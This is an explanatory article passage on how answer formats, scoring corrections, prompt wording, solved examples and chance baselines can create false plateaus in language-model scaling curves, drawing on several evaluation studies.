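*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates the two formats with a question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the letter format, the model sees basalt, iron, magma and quartz labelled A to D and has to give "B" the highest probability. In the cloze format, it sees only the question and has to give "iron" a higher probability than "basalt", "magma" or "quartz". OpenAI introduced cloze for testing GPT-3 because its models did much better with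 it. Cloze is closer to what a language model learns in training, which is to continue text. But it can't handle an option like "none of the above", which makes no sense unless the model sees the other options.

Cloze also needs corrections, because options differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question.

- Length. Every extra token lowers the probability of an option. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.01 has a log-likelihood of −4.6. A five-token answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.3 each has a log-likelihood of −6.0 and loses. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −4.6 and −1.2, and now the longer answer wins. Some harnesses divide by the number of characters instead.
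- Prior probability. Some phrases are rare whatever the question. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub". The correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". If "Bathtub" goes from 0.001 without the question to 0.01 with it, and "Whirlpool bath" from 0.00005 to 0.002, the question has made the first 10 times likelier and the second 40 times. The second option wins, although it is still the less probable of the two.

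Gu's team compared the corrections on 15 models and ten benchmarks, and none was best everywhere. The prior correction worked best on ARC Challenge for two thirds of the models, and dividing by characters worked best for all of them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Dividing by characters also gave some models slightly better scores on BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no", only because "yes" is one letter longer.

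### Two formats, two plateaus

The 15 models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge in the letter format, the eight weakest scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the cloze format, the same eight scored above chance, and their scores showed which of them were better. A scaling curve would therefore have started with a plateau in the letter format but not in cloze.

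The same thing happened within a single training run. Gu and colleagues tested snapshots of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU. Early in training, the cloze scores were informative but the letter scores were random. The letter scores began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and later overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off.

For strong models, cloze flattens the curve. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze, which made its error rate nearly five times as high. Cloze can also hide progress between generations of models. On a public leaderboard that used cloze, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B had nearly the same score, 59.4% and 60.2%. Their developer, Meta, reported 67.6% and 78.6% with letters.

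The best format also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with up to 24 billion parameters. These are average scores without any solved examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
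| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Letters did better on exam questions, where it helps to compare the options. Cloze did better where the task is to continue or complete a text. I suspect that the gap on ARC Challenge is somewhat inflated, because Lee's team divided by the number of tokens, and the comparison in *OLMES* had favoured the prior correction on that benchmark. The gap on HellaSwag is harder to explain away, and the results for individual models contain a nearly perfect false plateau:

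| Base model | Letters, no example | Letters, one example | Cloze, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 bn | 25.1% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 bn | 25.1% | 40.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral, 7 bn | 25.3% | 38.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 bn | 25.2% | 50.9% | 78.5% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 bn | 25.2% | 43.1% | 80.0% |
| Mistral Small, 24 bn | 25.2% | 74.6% | 81.0% |

The cloze column shows that the models had plenty of common sense and that it grew with size. The first column alone would suggest that a 24-fold increase in size does nothing for common sense. A single solved example raised the largest model's score by 49 points.

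These models could answer with letters. On ARC Challenge, again without examples, the largest one got 92.8% in the letter format. But the HellaSwag prompt had only an unfinished description, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", with nothing to indicate that a letter should follow. The version of the same 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions got 86.3% on this prompt, more than it got in cloze. So a model may be able to use letters on one test and not on another, and checking the format on one test doesn't show that it works on others.

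### A preference for one letter

The scores in the first column are also suspiciously alike. If six models guessed independently on the 10,042 questions in this version of HellaSwag, their scores would typically differ by about one percentage point from lowest to highest, but these differ by only 0.15. The most likely explanation is that all six models nearly always picked the same letter. Each would then score the percentage of questions for which that letter is right. Lee's team do not report which letters the models chose.

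Option-order bias is a model's tendency to favour a letter or a position in the list, regardless of the option's content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) mention in a footnote to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that small models often strongly prefer "A". The solved examples in a prompt could encourage such a preference, so *OLMES* avoids sets in which four of the five answers are A.

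A simple example shows how this bias creates a plateau. Suppose that the letter A always gets a bonus of 2 on its log-likelihood, and that the right letter gets a bonus of g, which grows with the model's knowledge. The model is then always correct when A is the right answer, but otherwise it is correct only if g exceeds 2. Accuracy therefore stays at 25% while g rises from 0 to 2, even though the model is learning. In reality g varies from question to question, so the curve would bend more gently.

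The average probability of the right letter does show the progress, rising from 25% when g is 0 to 39% when g is 1 and 55% when g is 1.9. Another remedy is to ask each question four times, with each option appearing once in each place, and average each option's log-likelihoods. Every option then gets the bonus for A once, so the bonus cancels out and the right option scores highest as soon as g is above zero. A majority vote over the four versions would not work as well, because a model that always answers "A" picks each option once.

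### Reporting the better format

*OLMES* tests every model in both the cloze and letter formats and reports the higher score. This is a sensible way to compare two models, because neither is penalized for a format it can't handle. But it can put a kink in a scaling curve even when both scores rise smoothly. If the letter score starts lower but rises faster, the reported score follows the cloze curve until the two cross and the letter curve after that, and the kink appears at the crossing.

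The Llama 2 models are a case in point. *OLMES* gives the version with 7 billion parameters 54.2% on ARC Challenge, from cloze, and the version with 13 billion 67.3%, from letters. Meta's own letter scores for them were 53.7% and 67.6%, so the two formats were about level at 7 billion parameters. On the leaderboard that used only cloze, the scores were 53.1% and 59.4%. Going from the smaller model to the larger one thus added about 14 points with letters and about 6 in cloze. A curve that follows the better format would take the slower path up to 7 billion parameters and the faster one from there, and it would look as if learning had sped up. (Meta and the leaderboard both put 25 solved examples in the prompt, so a difference in their number can't explain the gap between the two gains.)

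Picking the higher of two scores also adds a small upward bias, because it favours scores that are high by chance. On a test the size of ARC Challenge, the bias is at most about 0.8 points, and only near where the two curves cross. The kink is the larger problem, and plotting both curves avoids it.

Lee and colleagues go further by choosing a format for each question. They first used cloze only where an option completes the question as a natural sentence. Compared with using the better format throughout, this lowered scores on most benchmarks, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA. They then trained a small classifier to choose the format, based on which one the models had done better with. Scores rose by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, and they take this as a sign that fixed formats underestimate the models.

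I doubt that these gains reflect hidden ability. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier can send a question to the letter format exactly when the letter the model usually picks is correct. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this would give about 72% on HellaSwag and 88% on PIQA, and the reported scores are 71.8% and 88.4%. This model was at chance on both benchmarks in the letter format, so it is hard to see how the classifier could have told from the question alone when a letter would be correct.

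### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is supposed to avoid the cutoff in accuracy by using the shares of all the options. For one question with options j, where y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, it is

$$B = \sum_j \left(y_j - s_j\right)^2$$

The score for a test is the average over its questions, and lower is better. Four imaginary models on a balanced four-option test show how it behaves:

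| Model | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every option 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Always certain of A | 25% | 1.5 |
| Certain of one option, right 40% of the time | 40% | 1.2 |
| Gives one option 40% and the rest 20% each, right 40% of the time | 40% | 0.72 |

Uniform guessing gives (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. A fully confident model gets 0 when it is right and 1 + 1 = 2 when it is wrong, so a model that is right 40% of the time averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That is far worse than uniform guessing, even though the model is right more often than the 25% expected by chance. A fully confident model has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to beat 0.75.

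The Brier score therefore measures both how much a model knows and whether its confidence matches what it knows. A model that goes from being certain of A to spreading its probability evenly improves from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions. A model whose confidence always matches its accuracy improves only from 0.75 to 0.72 when its accuracy rises from 25% to 40%. So a smooth fall in the Brier score may have little to do with ability, and a real gain in ability near chance level may barely change the score.

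### A tipping point under three measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents the most direct evidence against the idea that the metric creates the plateau. The team, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks in English and Chinese, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

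Plotted against loss, the three models' scores fell on a single curve for each benchmark. A small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss. Performance improved from the beginning on eight benchmarks. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks.

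A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the ability appears when the loss falls below η, then the loss formula from the first section gives the size N* that a model needs when it trains on D tokens:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{a}{\eta - e - b/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

More training data makes N* smaller. Models below N* would produce a flat curve no matter how many were tested. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and the token vocabulary.

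Du's team then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The tipping point did not move. The Brier score fell before that point, but not below 0.75, so it was no better than uniform guessing.

They apply the same reasoning to the 2023 *Mirage* paper, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect *Mirage* divided the score by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would get 0.25 on a two-option task and about 0.19 on a four-option one, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth curve would then mostly show models becoming less overconfident.

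This is a fair objection to the LaMDA result, but Du's team go too far when they say that no improvement counts as real while the Brier score is still worse than the guessing baseline. If a fully confident model goes from 25% to 40% accuracy, its Brier score improves from 1.5 to 1.2. Both scores are worse than the baseline, but the model has still learned something. This doesn't affect the MMLU and C-Eval results, because accuracy was flat there too.

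### Could it be the letter format?

The tipping point might be when the models learned to answer with letters. Du and colleagues describe the tests as multiple choice with solved examples in the prompt, but do not name the format. Their discussion of the Brier score treats the four options of MMLU as A, B, C and D, which suggests letters. The flat scores also suggest letters, because a long stretch at 25% is typical of that format. With cloze, even a model with 1 billion parameters got 31.1% on MMLU in the *OLMES* tests, and OLMo-7B's scores were above chance early in training.

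If so, the models may have known some of the answers well before the loss reached 2.2. Continuous measures would not have revealed this knowledge, because Du's team took them from the same prompts. If a model can't connect the letter B with the option next to it, the probability of "B" doesn't reflect what the model knows. The continuous measures do count against an alternative explanation, a simple bias towards one letter. With such a bias, growing knowledge would have raised the average probability of the right letter even while accuracy stayed flat, as the example with the bonus for A showed.

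Results on RACE, a reading comprehension test, are evidence that the format doesn't fully explain the flat early scores on MMLU. Du's team say that the two tests used similar prompts, yet RACE scores improved from the start, which suggests that the models had at least some command of the format. Du's team conclude that MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge at high-school, college or professional level, while RACE supplies the text that contains the answer. The HellaSwag results weaken this argument a little, because they show that models can use answer letters on one test and fail to on another.

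The other is GSM8K, which has no answer options but had the same threshold. However, GSM8K requires long solutions and scores only the final answer, so its curve could be flat for a different reason, the multiplication of probabilities described in the previous section. In that case, it would be a coincidence that both curves turned at 2.2. Scoring the same snapshots on MMLU in cloze format would settle most of this question, but Du's paper does not include that test.

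### Equal training on the task

Another way to separate a model's knowledge from its skill with the format is to teach every model the format before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They briefly trained each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (about 30 million tokens), then tested it on MMLU.

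The team had started by trying to explain why models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older models with the same amount of computation. The gap shrank to half a point after the extra training, and it was also less than a point when the team tested MMLU in cloze format without any extra training. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in cloze format, but they were 11 to 12 points ahead once the team had rewritten the questions with lettered answers. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions, probably because their developers had put more material of that kind into the training data, but they did not know much more than the older ones.

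To locate the end of the plateau, the team fitted a curve that stays at the guessing rate r up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + k\,\max(0,\ \log C - c)$$

For the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models were trained on 64,000 of the extra questions, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which lowered the threshold by a factor of 23. A straight line with no threshold also fit the scores better, explaining 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

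The Pythia models are the clearest example. Before the extra training, they all scored at chance on MMLU, so scaling them up appeared useless. Afterwards, they followed much the same rising trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models.

On MMLU, the extra training probably taught the models the format rather than facts. The Pythia models had already trained on 300 billion tokens, about 10,000 times as many as the extra set contains, and quiz questions from other sources would cover only a little of MMLU's 57 subjects. The agreement with the cloze results also suggests that the models learned the format. The threshold moved down on GSM8K too, but there the models may well have learned mathematics, because the extra material consisted of some 600,000 mathematics problems.

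The fitted curve on MMLU is still flat below the scale of the 410-million-parameter model, and that part of the plateau may be genuine. The team also confirm Du's finding that switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU in the letter format. Changing the format or the training had a much larger effect than changing the metric.

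## Prompt wording, examples and room to reason

Besides the answer format, a tester chooses the wording of the instruction, the punctuation, the solved examples and whether the model may write out its working before it answers. Most scaling curves use the same choices for every model, but a prompt can suit some models better than others.

### How one prompt can flatten a curve

Let A be the share of questions that a model gets right when the prompt works, and let E be the share of questions on which a particular prompt does work. If the model gets nothing right when the prompt fails, and the prompt fails equally often on easy and hard questions, the score is the product of the two:

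$$S = A \times E$$

Three invented models show what this can do to a curve:

| Model | Ability (A) | Prompt works (E) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Large | 80% | 45% | 36% |

If ability doubles from the smallest model to the largest but the prompt works half as often, the score stays the same. The prompt could work less often on larger models if the tester had tuned it on the smallest one, or if larger models tended to explain their answers while the scoring program expected a single word.

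Sensitivity to prompts doesn't produce a plateau on its own. A prompt that worked on half of the questions at every model size would give scores of 20%, 30% and 40%, which are lower but still rise. If larger models handled the prompt better, so that E went from 10% to 50% to 90%, the scores would be 4%, 30% and 72%, rising faster than ability. For scores to plateau, E must fall as models grow, or vary so irregularly that a few scores happen to line up.

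### Punctuation, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the formatting of prompts without changing their words or meaning. They varied the separator after field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the style of list numbering. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt.

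The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On a task with four categories of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 4.3% is probably giving the same rare category nearly every time.

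Such small changes can matter partly because of how models split text into tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Their standard therefore puts a space before each answer label, so that the label in the list is the same token as the letter the model must produce.

Sclar's team also found that a good format for one model is often a poor one for another. A format that beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also beat it on the 13-billion version only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Using the same format for every model therefore puts each one at a nearly random disadvantage. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version led the other by at least 2 points, switching to a second format reversed the lead, again by at least 2 points, 14% of the time.

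Testing models with a single prompt format can hide a real gain from scale, as a rough calculation shows. Across 500 formats, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points on a typical task. Suppose a larger model is 4 points better on average, and its scores vary across formats by the same standard deviation, independently of the smaller model's. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points, and the larger model will score no higher than the smaller one on a single random format about 24% of the time. Averaging over ten formats reduces that to about 1%.

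### One word in the instruction

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks. They checked the rewrites by hand, which left about 175 to 240 valid versions per task, and compared up to 16 open models on these versions. On 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two versions that produced largely opposite rankings of the models.

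One pair of instructions gives two contradictory scaling curves. The models are two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and the task is to write a word without a certain letter:

| Instruction | 0.78 bn parameters | 3 bn parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a word that excludes the letter ..." | 54% | 19% |
| "Write a word that lacks the letter ..." | 12% | 81% |

The model seems to get worse as it grows when the prompt uses "excludes", but to improve sharply when it uses "lacks". Mizrahi's team picked this pair because the contrast was large. The test is also small, since the scores are all multiples of 1/26, presumably because there is one question for each letter of the alphabet. But replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in other sentences also lowered the smaller model's accuracy, by 28 points on average, and raised the larger one's by 46. The 11-billion-parameter version's accuracy changed by only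 1 point, so a curve that included it would have looked less strange.

Testing every model on hundreds of prompts takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that uses a limited number of test runs to estimate the distribution of a model's scores across more than 100 prompts. Its developers used it to study 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates.

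### Right answers that score zero

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. If the reference answer is "B" and option B is iron, a strict program may give no credit for "The answer is iron". A program that takes the first capital letter in the output would record "Answer: B" as A. A change of prompt can therefore lower the score by changing the form of the model's answers, even when their content stays the same.

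Several results from Mizrahi and colleagues look like this. They asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which of two words rhymes with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two words and 85% when a colon did. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that just didn't know the answers should have scored close to that. Most likely, the model wrote answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

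When Sclar's team required the output to begin with the exact answer, instead of comparing the probabilities of the valid options, the median gap between formats rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. They also counted how often the output matched any valid option, right or wrong. For the Falcon models, the correlation between that share and accuracy was above 0.93, so the scores mostly reflected whether the model had given a recognisable answer.

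Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC Challenge, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when they compared the log-likelihoods of the options. They then let the model write its answer freely and had a second language model judge whether it matched the reference. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

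A simple program can sometimes replace the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua's team used one that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

However, the experiment changes two things at once, because the model also produces its answer differently when it writes freely. All seven models were trained to follow instructions, and such a model may begin its response with "The answer is". The probability of a bare "B" as its first token is then a poor guide to which option it would choose. Most scaling curves use base models, which simply continue text, and the explanation fits those models less well. The seven models also don't form a series of sizes, so the study can't show whether rigid scoring flattens curves.

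Human graders then checked 600 answers on each benchmark, 12 for each of 50 questions. On 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict. Hua and colleagues conclude from this that templates hardly matter, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, all 12 verdicts matched on only 52% of questions. Averages can stay stable despite many such differences if the differences cancel out. That is good enough for a scaling curve, but not for someone who needs the answer to one question.

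### Does the problem shrink with size?

The evidence on size is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Sclar's team still found large gaps between the best and worst formats in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a median of 17 points over 320 formats. That figure is not comparable with the 7.5 points for the smaller models, because the gap tends to widen as researchers try more formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points in the 7-billion chat version of Llama 2 to 15.6 in the 70-billion version. The larger model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 points lower than with its best.

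A larger model's scores can vary more between prompts without the model being worse at handling them. A small model that scores near the bottom of the scale under every prompt has little room to drop. As ability grows, a bad prompt can lower the score by more, until the model approaches a perfect score and the spread has to shrink again.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that prompt sensitivity falls with model size. They split each model's preference for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, and measured how much these contributions changed when the prompt changed slightly. They didn't measure accuracy, and many contributions changed even when the final answer stayed the same, so this measure can improve without any effect on a scaling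 curve.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, give the most useful figures for recent models. They changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: typing and spacing errors, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added context, and paraphrase. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column also includes added context.

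| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 bn | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 bn | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 4 bn | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 bn | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3, 32 bn | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

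Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, and the losses of the two commercial models, both from 2025, support that. But the losses do get smaller from the smallest to the largest model in both open families. A bad prompt would therefore usually make these curves steeper, the opposite of a plateau. The exception is padding in the Qwen series, where the middle model lost 9 points more than the smallest. That could cancel most of the difference between two neighbouring models, which was roughly 2 to 10 points in this study, and leave a flat stretch or a dip. (Each figure is for that model's own worst padding, so a single prompt might have a smaller effect.)

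Paraphrasing the prompts barely lowered the open models' scores, which agrees with Hua's finding that rewording matters little when a model writes out its answer. Typing errors and stray symbols still lowered scores.

Romanou's team also separated hard questions from fragile ones. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance over all questions and prompt versions is the sum of two parts:

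$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{questions}}\left(\bar{Y}\right)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_{\text{questions}}\left[\text{Var}_{\text{prompts}}(Y)\right]}_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here Ȳ is the share of prompt versions under which the model gets a question right. A model can have an accuracy of 50% because it gets the same half of the questions right under every version, in which case all of the variance comes from difficulty. It can also have an accuracy of 50% because it gets every question right under half of the versions, in which case all of the variance comes from the prompt. The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each test once and some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the prompt.

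### Solved examples

Adding solved examples to a prompt can change the slope of a curve as well as its height. Gu and colleagues collected published scores for the Llama 2 models on ARC Challenge. In two sets of results that both used the cloze format with the same correction for length, the models had either no examples or 25:

| Examples in the prompt | 7 bn parameters | 13 bn parameters | Gain |
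|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 49.4% | 3.5 |
| 25 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 6.3 |

The examples helped the larger model more, so the curve without them makes scaling look less useful. The HellaSwag scores in the previous section are a more extreme case, since one example helped the largest model far more than the smallest. Some scores that fall as models grow can even rise instead when the prompt includes an example.

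### Room to reason

A prompt can also make a curve look flat by requiring the model to answer immediately. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so if it has to start with the final answer, it gets no more computation for a ten-step problem than for a one-step problem. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out intermediate steps first, usually by showing it examples solved step by step. The model can then use each written step to work out the next.

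Suppose a problem has five steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. Three models of increasing size get each step right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. When they write out their steps (chain of thought), they solve 3%, 33% and 77% of such problems. If all three score 10% when they answer directly, scores are flat without chain of thought and rise steeply with it. The smallest model does worse with chain of thought because it makes too many mistakes along the way.

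*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is relatively flat. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, the largest gain was with the biggest PaLM model on GSM8K, where all three conditions held.

The best-known test of whether prompt format can make scores look flat as models grow is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks. They include recommending films, counting objects and multistep arithmetic, according to *Chain of Code* (2023). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) says the set excludes tasks with too few examples, tasks without scores from human raters, and tasks on which the best reported model already beat the average rater. Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled the set in 2022, found that with chain-of-thought prompts,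 PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. On several tasks, scores stayed flat as models grew when direct prompts were used, but rose with chain-of-thought prompts.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with invalid reasoning helped about as much as examples with valid reasoning. This suggests that the examples probably helped mainly by getting the models to write out steps they could already take, rather than by teaching them how to solve the tasks.

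But BIG-Bench Hard can't show how many of BIG-bench's plateaus came from direct prompts. Its selection favours tasks on which models did badly under the original prompts, and therefore tasks that those prompts suited poorly. A new prompt would probably have improved some scores even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

The models' ability to solve these tasks without writing out their reasoning really was flat over the sizes tested, much as a person's mental arithmetic can stagnate while their written arithmetic improves. The direct-answer plateau was spurious only as evidence that the models couldn't solve the tasks at all.

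The tasks have since become too easy for leading models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) offers a harder replacement and lists several weaknesses of the old set: most problems take only a few steps of reasoning, guessing succeeds too often, and some tasks have shortcuts. In one task about geometric shapes, the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing instructions contain three line commands.

Written reasoning helps less with badly written prompts. Romanou's team tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typing errors, missing words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 answers for every one it made wrong, but the flaws still lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

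### The same prompt or the best prompt

Researchers who plot a scaling curve have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or to look for the best one for each.

Using a shared prompt makes a test easy to repeat and stops anyone from raising a favourite model's score by working harder on its prompt. It is also closer to ordinary use, since few users try 200 versions of a question. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi's team found a prompt under which the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model scored 74%, but its average over all prompts was 17%. A user would usually have seen performance closer to the average. Picking the highest of many scores also inflates the result, because some scores are high by chance.

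On the other hand, any single shared prompt favours some models over others, because Sclar found that formats rank very differently from model to model. This includes a benchmark's original wording. On one benchmark, OpenAI's davinci model scored 21 points higher with the original instructions than it did on average with paraphrases. And people who build a product around a model will normally search for a prompt that suits it, so its score with the best prompt is a better guide to the performance they will get.

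Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the maximum score over prompts when building a particular application, and the average when reporting on a new model as its developer. The choice can change how models compare. On their simple language tasks, Llama-based models were competitive with T5-based models at their best prompts but fell behind on average, because they failed almost completely on many other prompts.

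The best prompt matters more for a claim that larger models are no better at a task. One fair prompt that shows ability rising with scale refutes the claim, while a flat curve under one prompt may only mean that the prompt was bad. But testers have to search equally hard for the best prompt for every model. If they try 200 prompts on the newest model and only the default on older ones, the curve will rise even when ability is flat. They should also compute the final score on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

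## Chance levels and faulty answer keys

To judge a score, readers need to know what a model would get by guessing and what a perfect model would get. On a four-option test, people usually assume these are 25% and 100%, but either figure can be wrong. If guessing actually scores 15%, a model that has risen to 25% will still appear to be guessing. If a perfect model would get only 92%, the best models will seem to stall just below that.

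### What a guesser scores

A chance level depends on how the guesser guesses, not only on the test. In an invented test of 100 four-option questions, the right answer is A for 40 questions, B for 30, C for 20 and D for 10. None of these guessers reads the questions:

| Guessing strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Each letter equally often | 25% |
| Always A | 40% |
| Letters as often as they are right (40, 30, 20, 10) | 30% |
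| D 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 16% |

Let p be the share of a guesser's answers that are option i, and q the share of questions for which option i is right. A guesser who ignores the questions is right by coincidence only, so the two shares multiply:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that guessing each of k options equally often gives an expected accuracy of 1/k, even if some answers are right far more often than others. If every option is right equally often, any other guessing strategy also gives 1/k. Otherwise, the best strategy is to guess the most common answer every time, which testers call the majority-label baseline.

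The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. On an exam that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, guessing at random among four options earns zero on average.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that accept sound can recognise emotions in speech. It reports all three kinds of chance level: uniform guessing, always giving the most common label, and guessing with the model's own answer frequencies. On clips with no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15.7% right. Uniform guessing would get 12.5%, and always giving the most common label would get 32.6%. Guessing with Gemini's own answer frequencies would get only 9.3%, because Gemini often gave answers that were rarely right.

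So 15.7% is above chance by two standards and less than half of chance by the third. The 9.3% is the most useful comparison for telling whether the model used the sound at all. With 975 clips, a 6-point lead is too large to be luck, so the model did use the sound, though not well.

Two models can also have similar accuracy but different chance levels. On sarcastic speech without a transcript, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 36.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9%. Random guessing with each model's own answer frequencies would have scored 31.0% and 22.5%, so Gemini got much more information from the audio, even though a plot of accuracy would look like a plateau.

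This baseline fails when every question has the same right answer. In another part of the test, the models read emotionally neutral transcripts, and the right answer was always "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and baseline were both 96.6%. They had to match, because both are the share of questions that it answered with "neutral". Such a test can't distinguish a model that understands the text from one that answers "neutral" by default.

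### Answers that the program can't read

The 25% chance level assumes that every guess counts. If a model guesses among four options but the scoring program can read only 60% of its outputs, it scores 0.6 × 25% = 15%. Two quite different improvements would bring a larger model to 25%:

| Model | Readable outputs | Right among the readable | Score | Score with unreadable outputs counted as guesses |
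|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Larger, knows some answers | 60% | 42% | 25% | 35% |
| Larger, writes readable answers | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both larger models have changed, but anyone who compared them with the usual chance level would conclude that both are guessing, when only one is.

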